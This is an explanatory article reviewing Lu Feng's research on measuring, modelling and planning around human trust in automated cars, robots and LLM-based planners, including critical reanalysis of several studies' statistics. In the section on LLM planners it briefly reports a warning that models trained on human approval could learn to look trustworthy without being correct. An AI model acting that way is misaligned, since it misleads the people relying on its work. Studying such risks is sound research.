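# Lu Feng's research on modelling and predicting human trust in autonomous systems

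## Feng's research programme and the case for calibrated trust

Lu Feng is a computer scientist at the University of Virginia who studies how to make autonomous systems safe, especially automated cars, robots and other machines that share the physical world with people. Feng holds a doctorate from Oxford, was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, and is now an associate professor in Virginia's computer science and systems engineering departments. Much of the research draws on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a system must do and checking whether it does. Human trust is one strand of the research, and *Research Overview* describes two others, safeguards that act while a system is running and machine learning that stays within safety constraints. In the work on trust, Feng studies how people's trust in a machine changes as they use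 it, and how the machine can estimate that trust and use that estimate in planning. Feng does most of the work jointly with students at Virginia, researchers at Toyota, and specialists in formal verification at Birmingham and Oxford.

### What trust means in this work

The trust research began with cars that drive themselves part of the time. In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021), Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues considered vehicles that let drivers turn their attention elsewhere but still need them ready to step in. They took their definition of trust from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and in particular from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). As they read it, trust is a person's willingness to hand responsibility for an action to a machine and accept the risk of harm, based on their own judgement of what the machine can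 do. That judgement is about a particular task and can be wrong.

Feng and colleagues often call this "cognitive trust" to distinguish it from two other meanings of "trust" in computer science. In security, a system trusts a user who presents the right credentials. In online marketplaces and peer-to-peer networks, one program scores another on its past behaviour. Cognitive trust also covers a person's preferences and state of mind, which credentials and transaction records don't include.

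A driver's trust in an automated car is calibrated when it matches what the car can do in the situation at hand. For example, a car might be good at steering round stationary obstacles but sometimes fail to notice pedestrians in heavy rain. A driver with calibrated trust lets it pass an obstacle on a dry day and takes the wheel in the rain. Switching from automated to manual driving in this way is called a takeover. Drivers who take over at every obstacle on a dry day show undertrust, which is trust below the car's real ability. Overtrust makes a necessary takeover come late or never, as when a driver leaves the car to deal with someone stepping off the kerb in the rain.

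On the dry day, the calibrated driver behaves the same way as one who trusts the car blindly. Their behaviour differs only where the car is weak, so distinguishing calibrated trust from merely high trust requires a machine with known weaknesses.

Calibration also comes from Lee and See, as do two related ideas, resolution and specificity, which *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, sets out. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's ability changes. If a software update fixed the car's trouble with rain and the driver's trust barely changed, resolution would be low. Specificity is how closely trust follows the context. It is low if a driver has one general opinion of the car in both wet and dry weather. The driver in the example needs high specificity, since the same car deserves different levels of trust an hour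 apart.

Trust is also different from what the driver does. In Lee and See's account, trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex for its user to understand completely. A takeover is therefore imperfect evidence about trust, because a driver might take the wheel out of boredom. Lee and See add that reliance is often a matter of degree, and that they describe people as either engaging or disengaging automation mainly to keep the discussion tractable. Feng and colleagues make the same simplification when they record takeovers as yes or no.

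### Why more trust is not always better

The argument for calibrated trust appears in a sentence or two near the start of each of the main trust papers. In *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2019) argue most directly that undertrust leaves automation neglected or underused, while overtrust can lead to misuse, such as a driver taking back control too late. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023) make the same point about robots in general and use it to justify including trust requirements in a robot's task.

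The case for calibrated trust predates Feng's work. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly. Lee and See paired misuse with disuse, the failures that occur when people reject what automation can do, and argued that both can damage safety and profits. Feng and colleagues cite this literature but do not retest its central claim.

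The papers cite stronger evidence for the problem of undertrust than for the danger of overtrust. On undertrust, the 2021 paper cites a study that found distrust to be the main barrier to adopting driverless cars, and an experiment in which people with lower trust took over more often. On overtrust, it cites a BBC news report about fatal crashes of Teslas on Autopilot. Overtrust could cause such a crash, but so could a moment's distraction or a driver's confusion about which mode the car was in. The danger of overtrust is plausible and supported by decades of human-factors research, but these papers rely on that work and add little evidence of their own.

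Feng and colleagues add the engineering proposal that a machine should include the person's trust among the quantities it uses to plan. Sheng and colleagues observe that existing route planners optimise distance, time or energy, and some adapt to a user's habits, but none of those they reviewed accounts for trust. In their example, a driver may prefer a longer freeway route because they trust the car less on city streets full of pedestrians.

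The example shows how planning with trust can differ from calibrating it. If the car is excellent on city streets, sending the driver by the freeway respects their low trust and makes for a calmer trip, but leaves them with the same mistaken opinion of the car. If the car is poor on city streets, the driver's low trust was correct and the freeway is the better road. The planner chooses the freeway in both cases, and only someone who knows the car's real ability can tell whether the driver's trust needed correcting.

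### From selling cars to control signals

Feng's emphasis has changed over the years. The earliest statement is an interview with Feng and the human-factors engineer Inki Kim, University of Virginia's *How Much Would You Trust an Autonomous Vehicle?* It is undated, but a translation, NASA in Arabic's *ما مدى ثقتك بالسيارات ذاتية القيادة؟*, appeared on 4 September 2018, so the original was published by then. Feng's concern there is commercial as well as technical, because designers have to build in the factors that produce trust, safety above all, "or people will under-trust, and just won't buy autonomous cars". Feng and Kim suggest that a car could sound a tone, speak or vibrate the seat to show that it has detected a cyclist, then move over as a human driver would, without overwhelming its passengers with messages. The interview does not mention overtrust. But Feng expects hesitant buyers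 to change their minds "as the technologies prove trustworthy", which makes trust depend on performance and not just on persuasion.

Worry about undertrust was common at the time. Axios' *What AV companies can do to build trust among self-driving skeptics* (2018), published the same month as the translation, reported an American Automobile Association survey in which 73% of Americans said they would be too afraid to ride in a driverless car. Carmakers had an obvious interest in that number. Toyota was also close to Feng's work, since the 2019 and 2021 papers had seven authors each and Toyota employed three of the seven authors on each paper.

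A grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for a project on cognitive trust between people and autonomous vehicles gave the research its structure. CPS-VO, an online archive for NSF-funded work on systems that join software to physical machinery, lists Feng's talks and posters on the project from 2018 to 2021. Feng, in *CRII*, a set of slides for the November 2018 meeting, posed three questions:

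- How can researchers measure trust, and model mathematically how it evolves?
- How can they state properties of trust in a formal language, and verify them?
- How can a system explain decisions that involve trust, and how should engineers design one that establishes trust?

The measurement question got the most attention. In the 2019 study, people reported their trust while riding in a driving simulator. The 2021 paper fitted a model of changing trust to answers from an online study, then used it to choose routes. Work on formal specification began in the 2019 study, which searched the recordings for patterns in trust using temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens. Feng and colleagues returned to formal specification seriously only in 2023, when Yu and colleagues planned a car's movements to satisfy explicit conditions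 on its driver's trust. That work came after the project's last listed talk and had funding from a different NSF grant.

Feng's work on explanation was a separate line of research. *CRII* (Feng, 2021), a one-page summary of the project, lists a 2020 paper on contrastive explanations, which say why a planner chose one course over another, and a submission on tailoring explanations to a user's feedback. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) continued this work with teams of robots on search-and-rescue tasks. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about what the robots would do, earned bonuses for correct answers, and rated the explanations. These questions test whether people understand a machine. That understanding should help them trust it to the right degree, but someone can understand a robot's plan and still misjudge how often it fails.

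Throughout the project, its stated aims leaned towards raising trust. The 2018 slides describe a system that "establishes" trust, and the 2021 summary lists the "potential to increase user trust and acceptance" as the project's broader impact. In the same year, Feng warned of fatal overtrust in a paper on route planning. One line on a summary page is weak evidence, since funders ask for public benefits and acceptance sounds like one, but the papers and the project summaries still described different goals.

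Feng's current research page is closer to the papers. On it, Feng calls for treating people as "first-class agents in the loop" rather than as outside users, and lists "treating explanations and trust calibration as runtime control signals" as a key theme. A control signal is something a controller computes and acts on while the machine is working, as a thermostat acts on the gap between the actual and the desired temperature. The phrase most naturally means that a car would estimate during the drive whether its driver trusts it too much or too little, and try to correct either error, perhaps with an explanation or a warning. The page is undated, but much of the same description appears on the page *Lu Feng* from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder that supports Feng under its Science of Trustworthy AI programme, and the funder's site now advertises a 2025 impact report.

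Feng's published work contains part of that machinery. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2024, with Feng as senior author) presents a method that predicts what will happen next while allowing for uncertainty about the human. It then computes a margin of safety, which is how far the predictions satisfy or violate a safety requirement, and adjusts the machine's actions accordingly. A system for calibrating trust would also need to track the gap between what the person believes the machine can do and what it can do.

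The word "calibration" also has other meanings in these papers. Sheng and colleagues list calibrating individual drivers' trust dynamics as an open problem, by which they mean fitting the model's numbers to one person. Dong and colleagues calibrate the uncertainty of a neural network. A model calibrated to a driver can predict that driver's trust exactly even when the driver trusts the car far too much.

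### How a car can plan around trust it cannot see

A car cannot observe its driver's trust directly, so it has to infer it from what happens on the road and whether the driver takes over. Feng and colleagues use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) for this, a model for choosing actions step by step when part of the situation is hidden. The model has states (where the car is and how much the driver trusts it), actions (which road to take) and observations (what incident came up, whether the driver took over, whether the car coped). One set of probabilities describes how likely each observation is in each state, and another describes how the state changes afterwards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present one and on what has just happened, so the model does not need to track the rest of the journey.

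A simple example with made-up numbers illustrates the inference. Suppose trust is either low or high, and the car starts with no information about which applies, so it gives each a probability of 50%. This probability distribution over the hidden values is the belief state. The car now approaches a pedestrian. Suppose 80% of low-trust drivers take over in this situation and only 20% of high-trust drivers do. This driver does not take over. High-trust drivers are four times as likely not to, so the probability of high trust rises to 80%. The car then stops properly at the crossing while the driver watches. If a success like this raises 30% of low-trust drivers to high trust and doesn't change the trust of the others, the probability of high trust rises again, to 86%. If the driver had taken over, that probability would have fallen from 50% to 20% before any change in trust.

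In symbols, if $b(s)$ is the old belief in state $s$, then after action $a$ and observation $o$ the new belief in state $s'$ is

$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_s b(s)\,\mathcal{Z}(s,a,o)\,\mathcal{T}(s,a,o,s')}{\sum_s b(s)\,\mathcal{Z}(s,a,o)}$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is the probability of the observation and $\mathcal{T}$ the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. The denominator only makes the new probabilities add up to one.

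A policy is a rule that gives the machine's action for each belief state. A simple policy would take the short road past the crossing whenever the probability of high trust is above 70%, and the freeway otherwise. A planner that uses the driver's changing trust in this way is called trust-aware, and one that ignores it is called trust-free. Good policies are hard to compute because there are infinitely many belief states, even with only two levels of trust. For problems of realistic size, researchers usually settle for approximations.

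A POMDP does not inherently favour calibrated trust. The planner searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, or the best chance of meeting a stated requirement, and the modeller chooses that reward or requirement. If the modeller rewards only successful automated driving, the policy will favour actions that make the driver less likely to take over. To make the policy favour calibrated trust, the modeller could add a penalty for the gap between the driver's estimated trust and the car's real ability.

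The probabilities matter as much as the reward, and the 80% and 30% above were not based on data. Parasuraman and Riley warned that large differences between individuals make it hard to predict when people will use automation. A planner that relies on such predictions needs records of how real people's trust changed.

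## Measuring trust in user studies

Feng and colleagues have measured trust with questionnaires, ratings that drivers enter on the steering wheel during the trip, and physiological signals such as heart rate. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) sort the field's measures into self-reports, behaviour and physiology. Under that scheme, the questionnaires and the more frequent steering-wheel ratings are both self-reports, while driver takeovers count as behaviour.

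### What each measure can show

For the online study behind their route planner, Sheng and colleagues adapted four questions from earlier work by Bonnie Muir. Participants rated how well they could predict the car, how far they could count on it, how much faith they had that it would cope with similar incidents, and how much they trusted it overall. The researchers averaged the four answers into one rating from 1 to 7. Averaging reduces the effect of a careless answer, but it also combines predictability with trust. A passenger who is certain that the car will brake too late can predict it very well, and so scores high on the first question.

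The timing of surveys is a bigger problem. *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* (2026) points out that a survey at the end of a drive reduces trust over the whole drive to one number, which memory or the drive's outcome can bias.

Drivers press the left steering-wheel button to lower their trust rating by one point and the right button to raise it, which records how their trust changes during the drive. But a single number has to represent the whole concept of trust. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, advise researchers to use one-item measures only when they have no alternative, and to back up the findings in later studies. An unchanged rating is also hard to interpret. If a pedestrian steps out and the rating stays at 3, the driver may trust the car as much as before, or may be too busy watching the pedestrian to press a button.

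Sensors can record a driver's sweat, pulse and pupil width continuously, without the driver having to do anything. But researchers still have to show that these signals change with trust and not with something else.

### The 2019 simulator study

Sheng and colleagues used the buttons and the body sensors together in 2019. They recruited 19 students at Virginia, 63% of them women, with a mean age of about 23. Each student completed 16 trials of 180 seconds in a driving simulator that tilts and turns like a car. Every trial contained four hazards: a pedestrian crossing the road, an obstacle in the lane, a slow cyclist, and an oncoming truck in the next lane. Trust was scored on a scale from 1 to 5 and started at 3.

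The 16 trials covered every combination of four alarm patterns, two kinds of weather and two driving modes. The weather was either sunny or rainy, with visibility down to 240 metres in the rain. In the fully autonomous mode the car ignored the wheel and pedals, while in the semi-autonomous mode the driver could take over at will. The alarm patterns, with the average trust that drivers reported under each, were:

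- all four alarms working: 3.51
- all four working, plus a false alarm between the third and fourth hazards: 3.44
- all four working, plus a false alarm early in the trial: 3.29
- all four missing: 3.18

Trust differed significantly between alarm patterns (F(3,303) = 3.11, p = 0.026). In follow-up comparisons, trust was significantly lower when all the alarms were missing than when all of them worked, and lower than when there was a late false alarm.

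The effect was small, although the paper prints an effect size of 0.76, which would mean that the alarms explained about three quarters of the variation in trust. That number does not fit the F value. The usual measure, partial eta squared, follows directly from F and its degrees of freedom:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{3 \times 3.11}{3 \times 3.11 + 303} \approx 0.03$$

The alarm pattern explained roughly 3% of the variation that the other factors did not explain. Drivers rated the car a third of a point lower on a five-point scale when it gave no alarms.

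Sheng and colleagues found no significant effect on trust of driving mode (3.34 in the fully autonomous mode and 3.39 in the semi-autonomous mode, p = 0.64) or weather (p = 0.26). There is reason to doubt the weather result. Average trust was 3.47 in the sun and 3.13 in the rain. This gap is as large as the one between working and missing alarms, and it should have been easier to detect because each weather condition had twice as many trials as each alarm condition. The two weather averages also imply an overall mean of 3.30, while the four alarm averages imply about 3.36 for the same trials, so one of the printed figures is probably wrong.

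Men reported more trust than women (3.64 versus 3.24, p = 0.001). But the test has 302 residual degrees of freedom, as if nearly every trial were independent evidence about men and women. The study had only seven men, so one or two unusually trusting men could produce much of the difference.

The body signals did not match the trust ratings. Alarm pattern changed reported trust but had no detectable effect on heart rate variability, the fluctuation in time between heartbeats. Weather had no significant effect on reported trust but did change pupil size and the number of peaks in skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Researchers often read wide pupils and frequent skin peaks as signs of stress, but pupils were wider in the rain (4.05 mm against 3.82 mm), while skin peaks were more frequent in the sun (16.5 per trial against 15.2). Pupils widen in dim light, so a dimmer picture on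 the screen could explain the difference in pupil size without any change in trust or stress.

Sheng and colleagues called these signals "complementary indicators of trust" and left their relationship to the ratings for future work. In later papers the group interpreted the same kinds of signal differently. Pakdamanian, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA*, tested gentle early warnings for drivers who were reading or watching films, and used heart rate variability to measure mental workload and peaks in skin conductance to measure stress. This interpretation is as reasonable as the first, since a driver may sweat in response to the film rather than because the car seems unsafe.

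Combining many signals may measure trust better than using each one alone. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) had 12 people supervise a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. The participants wore sensors for the brain, heart, skin, breathing and eyes, and rated their trust every 45 seconds. The resulting model explained about 64% of the variation in ratings from trials not used to train it. However, those trials came from the same 12 people, and the model also used button clicks and answers to background surveys, so its accuracy may partly reflect differences in how much each person tends to trust machines. A model like this could reduce the need to ask people for ratings, but it cannot correct inaccurate ratings because it is trained on them.

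### Searching individual drives for patterns

An average over a trial also hides the order of events, so Sheng and colleagues searched each recording with Signal Temporal Logic, a temporal logic for measurements that vary over time. Each formula is either true or false of a recording and can include time limits in seconds.

One formula reads, in words: at some point in the trial a hazard appeared, no alarm sounded, and the driver's trust fell within the next 10 seconds. In symbols:

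$$\Diamond\,(\text{hazard} \wedge \text{no alarm} \wedge \Diamond_{[0,10]}\ \text{trust falls})$$

The diamond means "eventually", the subscript gives the time limit in seconds, and $\wedge$ means "and". Sheng and colleagues ran the program Breach on the recordings, which had ten readings per second, and counted the trials that satisfied each formula.

This formula was true of 51 of the 76 trials with missing alarms (67.1%). The matching formula for working alarms was true of 117 of 228 trials (51.3%). Trust rose within 10 seconds in 51.3% of the trials with missing alarms and 59.2% of those with working ones. The percentages for rises and falls add up to more than 100% because one trial can count as both, for example if trust falls after the cyclist and rises after the truck.

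These are percentages of trials, not of alarms, and each trial had four hazards and so four chances for trust to fall. If those chances were independent, which is only roughly plausible, trust would have fallen after about 24% of missing alarms and 16% of working ones. False alarms came only once per trial, and trust fell after 25.2% of them. A single false alarm may therefore have lowered trust about as often as a single missing one, although the paper's per-trial figures are 25.2% and 67.1%.

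The buttons may also have distorted the counts. The software set trust to zero whenever a driver switched to manual driving, and the formulas for missing and working alarms do not require the car to be in automated mode. A driver who took the wheel because of the pedestrian and then gave back control could therefore register as a fall in trust followed by a rise. Unless the researchers removed these cases first, some of the falls record only a switch to manual driving.

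The formulas for quiet stretches avoid this problem because they require 30 seconds of automated driving with no events. Trust rose during such a stretch in 86 of 275 trials and fell in 51. Drivers seem to have grown somewhat more trusting when nothing was happening, but this is a weak reason to trust the car, since driving on an empty road gives little evidence of how it handles a cyclist.

Sheng and colleagues also replaced the fixed 10-second limit with one fitted to each person, using a program that finds the tightest limit consistent with that person's recordings. They reported limits for four participants, averaged over rises and falls in trust after early and late false alarms: 2.6 seconds for participant A, 4.75 for B, about 6.5 for C and 6.3 for D. Participant A raised trust within 1.0 second of an early false alarm, and D took up to 8.9 seconds.

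People plainly differ, but the size of the differences is uncertain. The study produced 16 reaction times (four for each person) from only 25 different trials, and Sheng and colleagues warn that the values may be inaccurate for that reason. One slow button press could change any of them by several seconds. The analysis shows that the method can describe one person at a time, but the values are not yet reliable enough to use in a car.

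### Predicting takeovers with DeepTake

For some purposes, a car might only need to predict whether its driver will take over when asked, without measuring trust. In *DeepTake*, Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to make this prediction. They recruited 20 people but lost sensor data for three, so they analysed data from 17. Each person sat at a simple desktop simulator and talked, used a phone, read or did arithmetic while the car drove itself. Each met 45 situations that might call for a takeover. The alarm was correct in 18 of them and false in another 18, and in the other 9 a hazard appeared without an alarm.

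DeepTake used data from the 10 seconds before each situation: eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance, the driver's current task, and vehicle data such as speed and lane position. It also used the driver's gender and survey answers about workload and stress. Pakdamanian and colleagues compared its three predictions with those of six standard machine-learning methods.

| Prediction | Possible outcomes | DeepTake's accuracy | Best other method |
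|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | takes over, or does not | 96% | 92% |
| Time | under 2.6 seconds, 2.6 to 6.1 seconds, over 6.1 seconds | 93% | 73% |
| Quality | stays in the blocked lane, moves over about one lane, swerves too far | 83% | 82% |

DeepTake outperformed older methods mainly in predicting takeover time. It barely beat the best of them on takeover quality, and its accuracy on time dropped to 77% when there were five time classes instead of three. The paper reports about two million observations, but these are sensor readings from 17 young adults across 765 situations. Pakdamanian and colleagues say they kept each person's data in a single cross-validation group, which guards against the model memorising individuals. They also acknowledge that performance might differ in other scenarios and on real roads.

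DeepTake neither uses trust as an input nor predicts it. Even when it correctly predicts that a driver will ignore an alarm, it does not show why. The driver may trust the car to cope, or may be busy texting. Half of the alarms that sounded in this experiment were false, so a driver might also reasonably have stopped believing them, whatever they thought of the car's driving. Likewise, a driver who took over may only have been following the experimenters' instructions.

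Behaviour and stated trust often go together, but not reliably. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites one study that found a strong relationship between them and others in which they diverged. One of these others, an experiment with a question-answering bot, is the source of the term "trust reliance paradox". Walker and colleagues partly explain the divergence by noting that workload and time pressure also affect whether people rely on a machine.

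A distracted driver needs an alert, one who overtrusts the car needs to learn where it fails, and one who no longer trusts the alarm needs a better alarm. These differences matter when the car tries to fix the cause, but they matter little when it only has to decide whether to sound a louder warning in the next ten seconds. DeepTake's prediction is more useful for that decision.

### Comparing trust with judgement

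A trust rating measures how much someone trusts a machine, but not whether that trust is warranted. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which Feng co-authored, helps assess this by recording both trust ratings and people's accuracy in judging the machine's work. The machines were planners, which are programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. One was a classical solver, which searches systematically and always produced a correct plan. The other three were versions of a planner built on GPT-4o, a large language model (LLM) from OpenAI, and the researchers arranged for exactly half of their plans to be correct. Current models are much stronger, but because the researchers fixed the failure rate, the study measures how people respond to a half-reliable planner rather than how good GPT-4o was.

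The 30 participants, recruited online, looked at plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. Each person saw two plans from each planner, with the planners in random order. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 before and after an "intervention", decided whether to accept or reject each plan, and earned a bonus for correct decisions. In the intervention for the solver and the plain LLM planner, participants learned only whether the plan was right. The second LLM planner also explained the verdict, for example by naming a ball the robot had failed to move. With the third, participants chose a step from which the model should rewrite the plan, and saw the new version.

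| Planner | Correct plans | Trust before | Trust after | Plans judged correctly, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical solver | all | 5.68 | 6.27 | 1.76 |
| Plain LLM | half | 3.97 | 3.85 | 1.52 |
| LLM with explanation | half | no significant difference from plain LLM | no significant difference from plain LLM | 1.76 |
| LLM with refinement | half | 4.12 | 4.45 | 1.38 |

Correctness had by far the clearest effect on trust. People trusted the solver more than the plain LLM planner both before and after the verdict (p < 0.001 each time), as calibrated trust requires. Correctness had no significant effect on how accurately people judged the plans (p = 0.071). The solver's higher accuracy score could also partly reflect blind acceptance, because someone who accepts every plan without reading it judges both of the solver's plans correctly but only one of the LLM's.

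Explanations significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.020) without changing trust. Chen and colleagues suggest that explanations may have helped people calibrate their trust by exposing the planner's limits. The order of the questions allows a simpler interpretation. With the solver and the plain LLM planner, people accepted or rejected a plan before they saw the verdict. With explanations, they decided after reading that the plan was wrong and why, so an improvement in accuracy was to be expected. The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand, and an LLM that explains its own faulty plan might well justify it.

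The refinement result is worrying because trust was higher than with the plain LLM planner and accuracy was lower, although neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues interpret this as possible overtrust, since people may assume that a revised plan is better even though the same model wrote both. They also warn that models trained on human approval could learn to look trustworthy without being correct. That may well be true, but this experiment only weakly supports it. The ratings after the intervention aren't directly comparable, because participants had just learned that the plain LLM planner had produced wrong plans, while the refinement screen didn't show whether a plan was correct. This difference alone may explain why refinement received higher trust ratings.

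Even so, researchers can learn more from the two measures together than from either alone. Suppose a planner produces one good plan and one bad one, and two people each judge one of them correctly. The first person rates their trust at 6 and accepts both plans. The second rates theirs at 2 and rejects both. Their accuracy is the same, but their ratings suggest that the first overtrusts the planner and the second undertrusts it. A third person also rates their trust at 6 but checks the work and rejects the bad plan, so their high trust does no harm.

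This works for individuals, but group averages can hide the difference. The first two people average a trust rating of 4 and an accuracy of one in two, and the same averages could come from people with moderate trust who cannot judge a plan. To show that refinement causes overtrust, Chen and colleagues would need to report how often people accepted bad plans separately from how often they rejected good ones.

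## Predicting trust and takeovers to choose a route

To choose a route based on trust, a car has to predict whether the driver will take over at the next incident and how the incident will change the driver's trust. In *Trust-Based Route Planning for Automated Vehicles*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021) estimated both from their online study and tested the resulting route across a small map in a driving simulator. A longer journal version followed in 2022.

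### The online study

One hundred people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small tasks. They first rated their trust in automated vehicles from 1 to 7. Next they watched a video showing the driver's view as a car approached an incident, and said whether they would take over. Depending on their answer, a second video showed either the car or a human driver dealing with the incident. They then answered the four trust questions adapted from Muir. Each person completed nine trials in random order, three each with a pedestrian crossing the road, an obstacle in the lane, and an oncoming truck in the next lane.

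In the journal version, Sheng and colleagues explain that the car never failed because the university's ethics board restricted videos of crashes and near-crashes. The data therefore show how trust changes after a success or a takeover, but not how far it drops after a failure.

### From trust to a takeover

The model updates trust in one step per incident. If $u_t$ is the driver's trust before an incident, trust afterwards follows a bell curve:

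$$u_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\alpha u_t + \beta,\ \sigma^2)$$

The centre of the curve is a linear function of the old trust, and $\sigma$ accounts for differences in how people react. The coefficients depend on the type of incident and on whether the driver took over, which gives six versions of the update. With made-up values of $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.7$, a driver whose trust is 3 would move to 3.4 on average, and a driver whose trust is 6 would move to 6.1. The model treats questionnaire answers as noisy readings of $u_t$.

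In the fitted model, trust tended to rise when people left the car in charge and to stay level or fall when they took over. This is plausible, because someone who takes over doesn't see the car succeed. But participants chose whether to take over, and those who did may have been warier to begin with. Part of the difference in trust could therefore come from existing differences between people, but the planner treats all of it as an effect of the drive.

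For takeovers, the model first turns trust into a belief $b$, the driver's estimate of the chance that the car will cope:

$$b = S(\kappa u + \lambda), \qquad S(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The sigmoid function $S$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\kappa$ and $\lambda$ are fitted separately for each type of incident. The model then weighs what the driver stands to gain or lose, using these rewards:

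| | Pedestrian | Obstacle | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car succeeds | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Car fails | −9 | −6 | 0 |
| Driver takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sheng and colleagues gave the highest reward to the hardest task and the largest penalty to the worst accident. An empty road has a reward of 5, and manual driving has none because the researchers wanted drivers to be free to read or use their phones.

The chance that the driver does not take over is $S(b\,r_s + (1-b)\,r_f)$, where $r_s$ and $r_f$ are the rewards for success and failure. For a pedestrian this is $S(3b - 9(1-b))$, or $S(12b-9)$. A driver who is 90% sure that the car will stop leaves it in charge 86% of the time, and one who is 60% sure does so only 14% of the time. A driver who is 75% sure is equally likely to take over or not. Small changes in trust can therefore have large effects. If $\kappa$ were 0.9 and $\lambda$ were −2.3,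 raising the trust rating from 3 to 5 would raise the driver's belief from 60% to 90%, and so raise the chance of leaving the car in charge from 14% to 86%.

The reward table both scores the route and represents the driver's own preferences. If the researchers had multiplied every reward by ten, the scores would have meant the same thing, but the predicted drivers' choices would have become almost deterministic. The driver who is 90% sure would almost never take over for a pedestrian. The formula does not adjust for the scale of the rewards.

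To check whether trust improved the predictions, Sheng and colleagues fitted a second takeover model in which belief depends only on the type of incident. The log-likelihood, which measures how probable the recorded answers are under a model, was −359.37 with trust and −446.83 without it (closer to zero is better). If those figures cover only the 900 takeover decisions, the probability assigned to people's actual decisions had a geometric mean of about 67% in the model with trust and 61% in the model without it.

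That is a clear improvement in fit, though the paper reports no test on people left out of the fitting. The comparison also doesn't separate differences between people from changes in trust over time. The model without trust gives all 100 people the same belief about pedestrians, while the model with trust can distinguish a nervous person from a relaxed one, so the model with trust would fit better even if nobody's trust had changed during the study. To find out whether following the changes helps, the researchers would need to compare the model with trust to one that gives each person their own fixed belief.

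### Why the order of incidents matters

The map has 11 locations, labelled A to K, and the car must get from A to K. Each road has at most one incident, and the car knows in advance what it might meet on the next road. Sheng and colleagues put the trust update and the takeover model into a POMDP and computed the best route. Then they did the same with the takeover model that ignores trust. The two routes were:

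| Planning | Route | First road | Second road | Third road | Last road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-aware | A-D-G-J-K | truck | empty | obstacle | pedestrian |
| Trust-free | A-C-E-H-K | pedestrian | empty | obstacle | truck |

The routes have the same incidents, but the truck and the pedestrian come in the opposite order. The car handles every incident, so each route is worth 11 points (1 + 5 + 2 + 3) if the driver never takes over. The order matters only because it can change how often the driver takes over.

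The made-up coefficients above show how. Suppose a driver's trust starts at 3 and the first three roads each raise it by the update described earlier, bringing it to about 4. If the pedestrian comes first, the driver leaves the car in charge 14% of the time, and the expected reward is 0.4 points. If the pedestrian comes last, the chance is 61% and the expected reward is 1.8 points. Moving the truck to the front has little effect on its expected reward, because its formula reduces to $S(b)$, which stays between 50% and 73% whatever the driver believes. Since the truck is worth one point, the order can't change its expected reward by more than 0.23 points. The trust-aware planner therefore puts the truck first and the pedestrian last.

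The trust-free planner's model fixes the chance of a takeover at each incident, so the expected score is the same sum in any order. The journal version also sets the discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less, to 1, so timing makes no difference either. Under the paper's own assumptions, the two routes therefore tie, and the baseline's order depended only on how the software broke the tie. The trust-free planner could just as well have returned the trust-aware route, which would have left no difference between the routes to test.

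### The simulator test

The researchers recruited 22 people from the university, with an average age of about 24, and randomly assigned 11 to each route. After five minutes of training, they set off in automated mode in the tilting simulator used in the 2019 study. An alarm and an on-screen message announced each incident. Anyone who took over had to hand control back after the incident.

Drivers on the trust-aware route scored higher on the planner's own rewards (F(1,20) = 9.14, p ≈ 0.007). The route accounted for roughly 31% of the variation in scores, a large effect for a study of this kind. But because the car never failed, the score is only a weighted count of takeovers. No one took over for the truck, so every driver must have scored 6, 8, 9 or 11, depending on whether they took over for the pedestrian, the obstacle, both or neither.

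The result supports the claim that order affects takeovers. It is weaker evidence for the planner, because the simple rule "start with the easy incidents" would have led to the same choice between the two routes. Drivers on the trust-free route also met the pedestrian as their first incident, minutes after learning the controls, and some may have taken over because the simulator was unfamiliar. Each group followed a fixed route, so the experiment did not test whether a car can infer trust from takeovers during the drive and change its plans.

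The takeover formula predicts far too high a takeover rate for trucks. Even a driver who is certain the car will cope should take over 27% of the time. If that were right, the chance of 22 independent drivers all leaving the car in charge would be about one in a thousand. The formula gives a 50% chance of a takeover when the driver has nothing to gain or lose, and the single point at stake with a truck lowers that too little. Sheng and colleagues describe the observed trends as consistent with the predictions, and the ranking is consistent, with pedestrians causing the most takeovers, then obstacles, then trucks. The error for trucks matters little for the choice between these two routes, but on a map with many minor incidents the planner would predict many takeovers that never happen.

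Drivers also reported their trust with the steering-wheel buttons. On the trust-aware route, average trust rose on the first two roads, fell at the obstacle, and fell further at the pedestrian. On the trust-free route, it dropped sharply at the pedestrian and then climbed slowly to the end. Trust was generally higher on the trust-aware route. It fell at the obstacle on the trust-aware route but rose there on the trust-free route, although both groups met the obstacle on the third road. Sheng and colleagues attribute the falls to harder and riskier incidents, which doesn't explain the rise. The update formula could explain it, because when $\alpha$ is below 1 the formula moves trust towards a middle value, lowering it in trusting drivers and raising it in wary ones.

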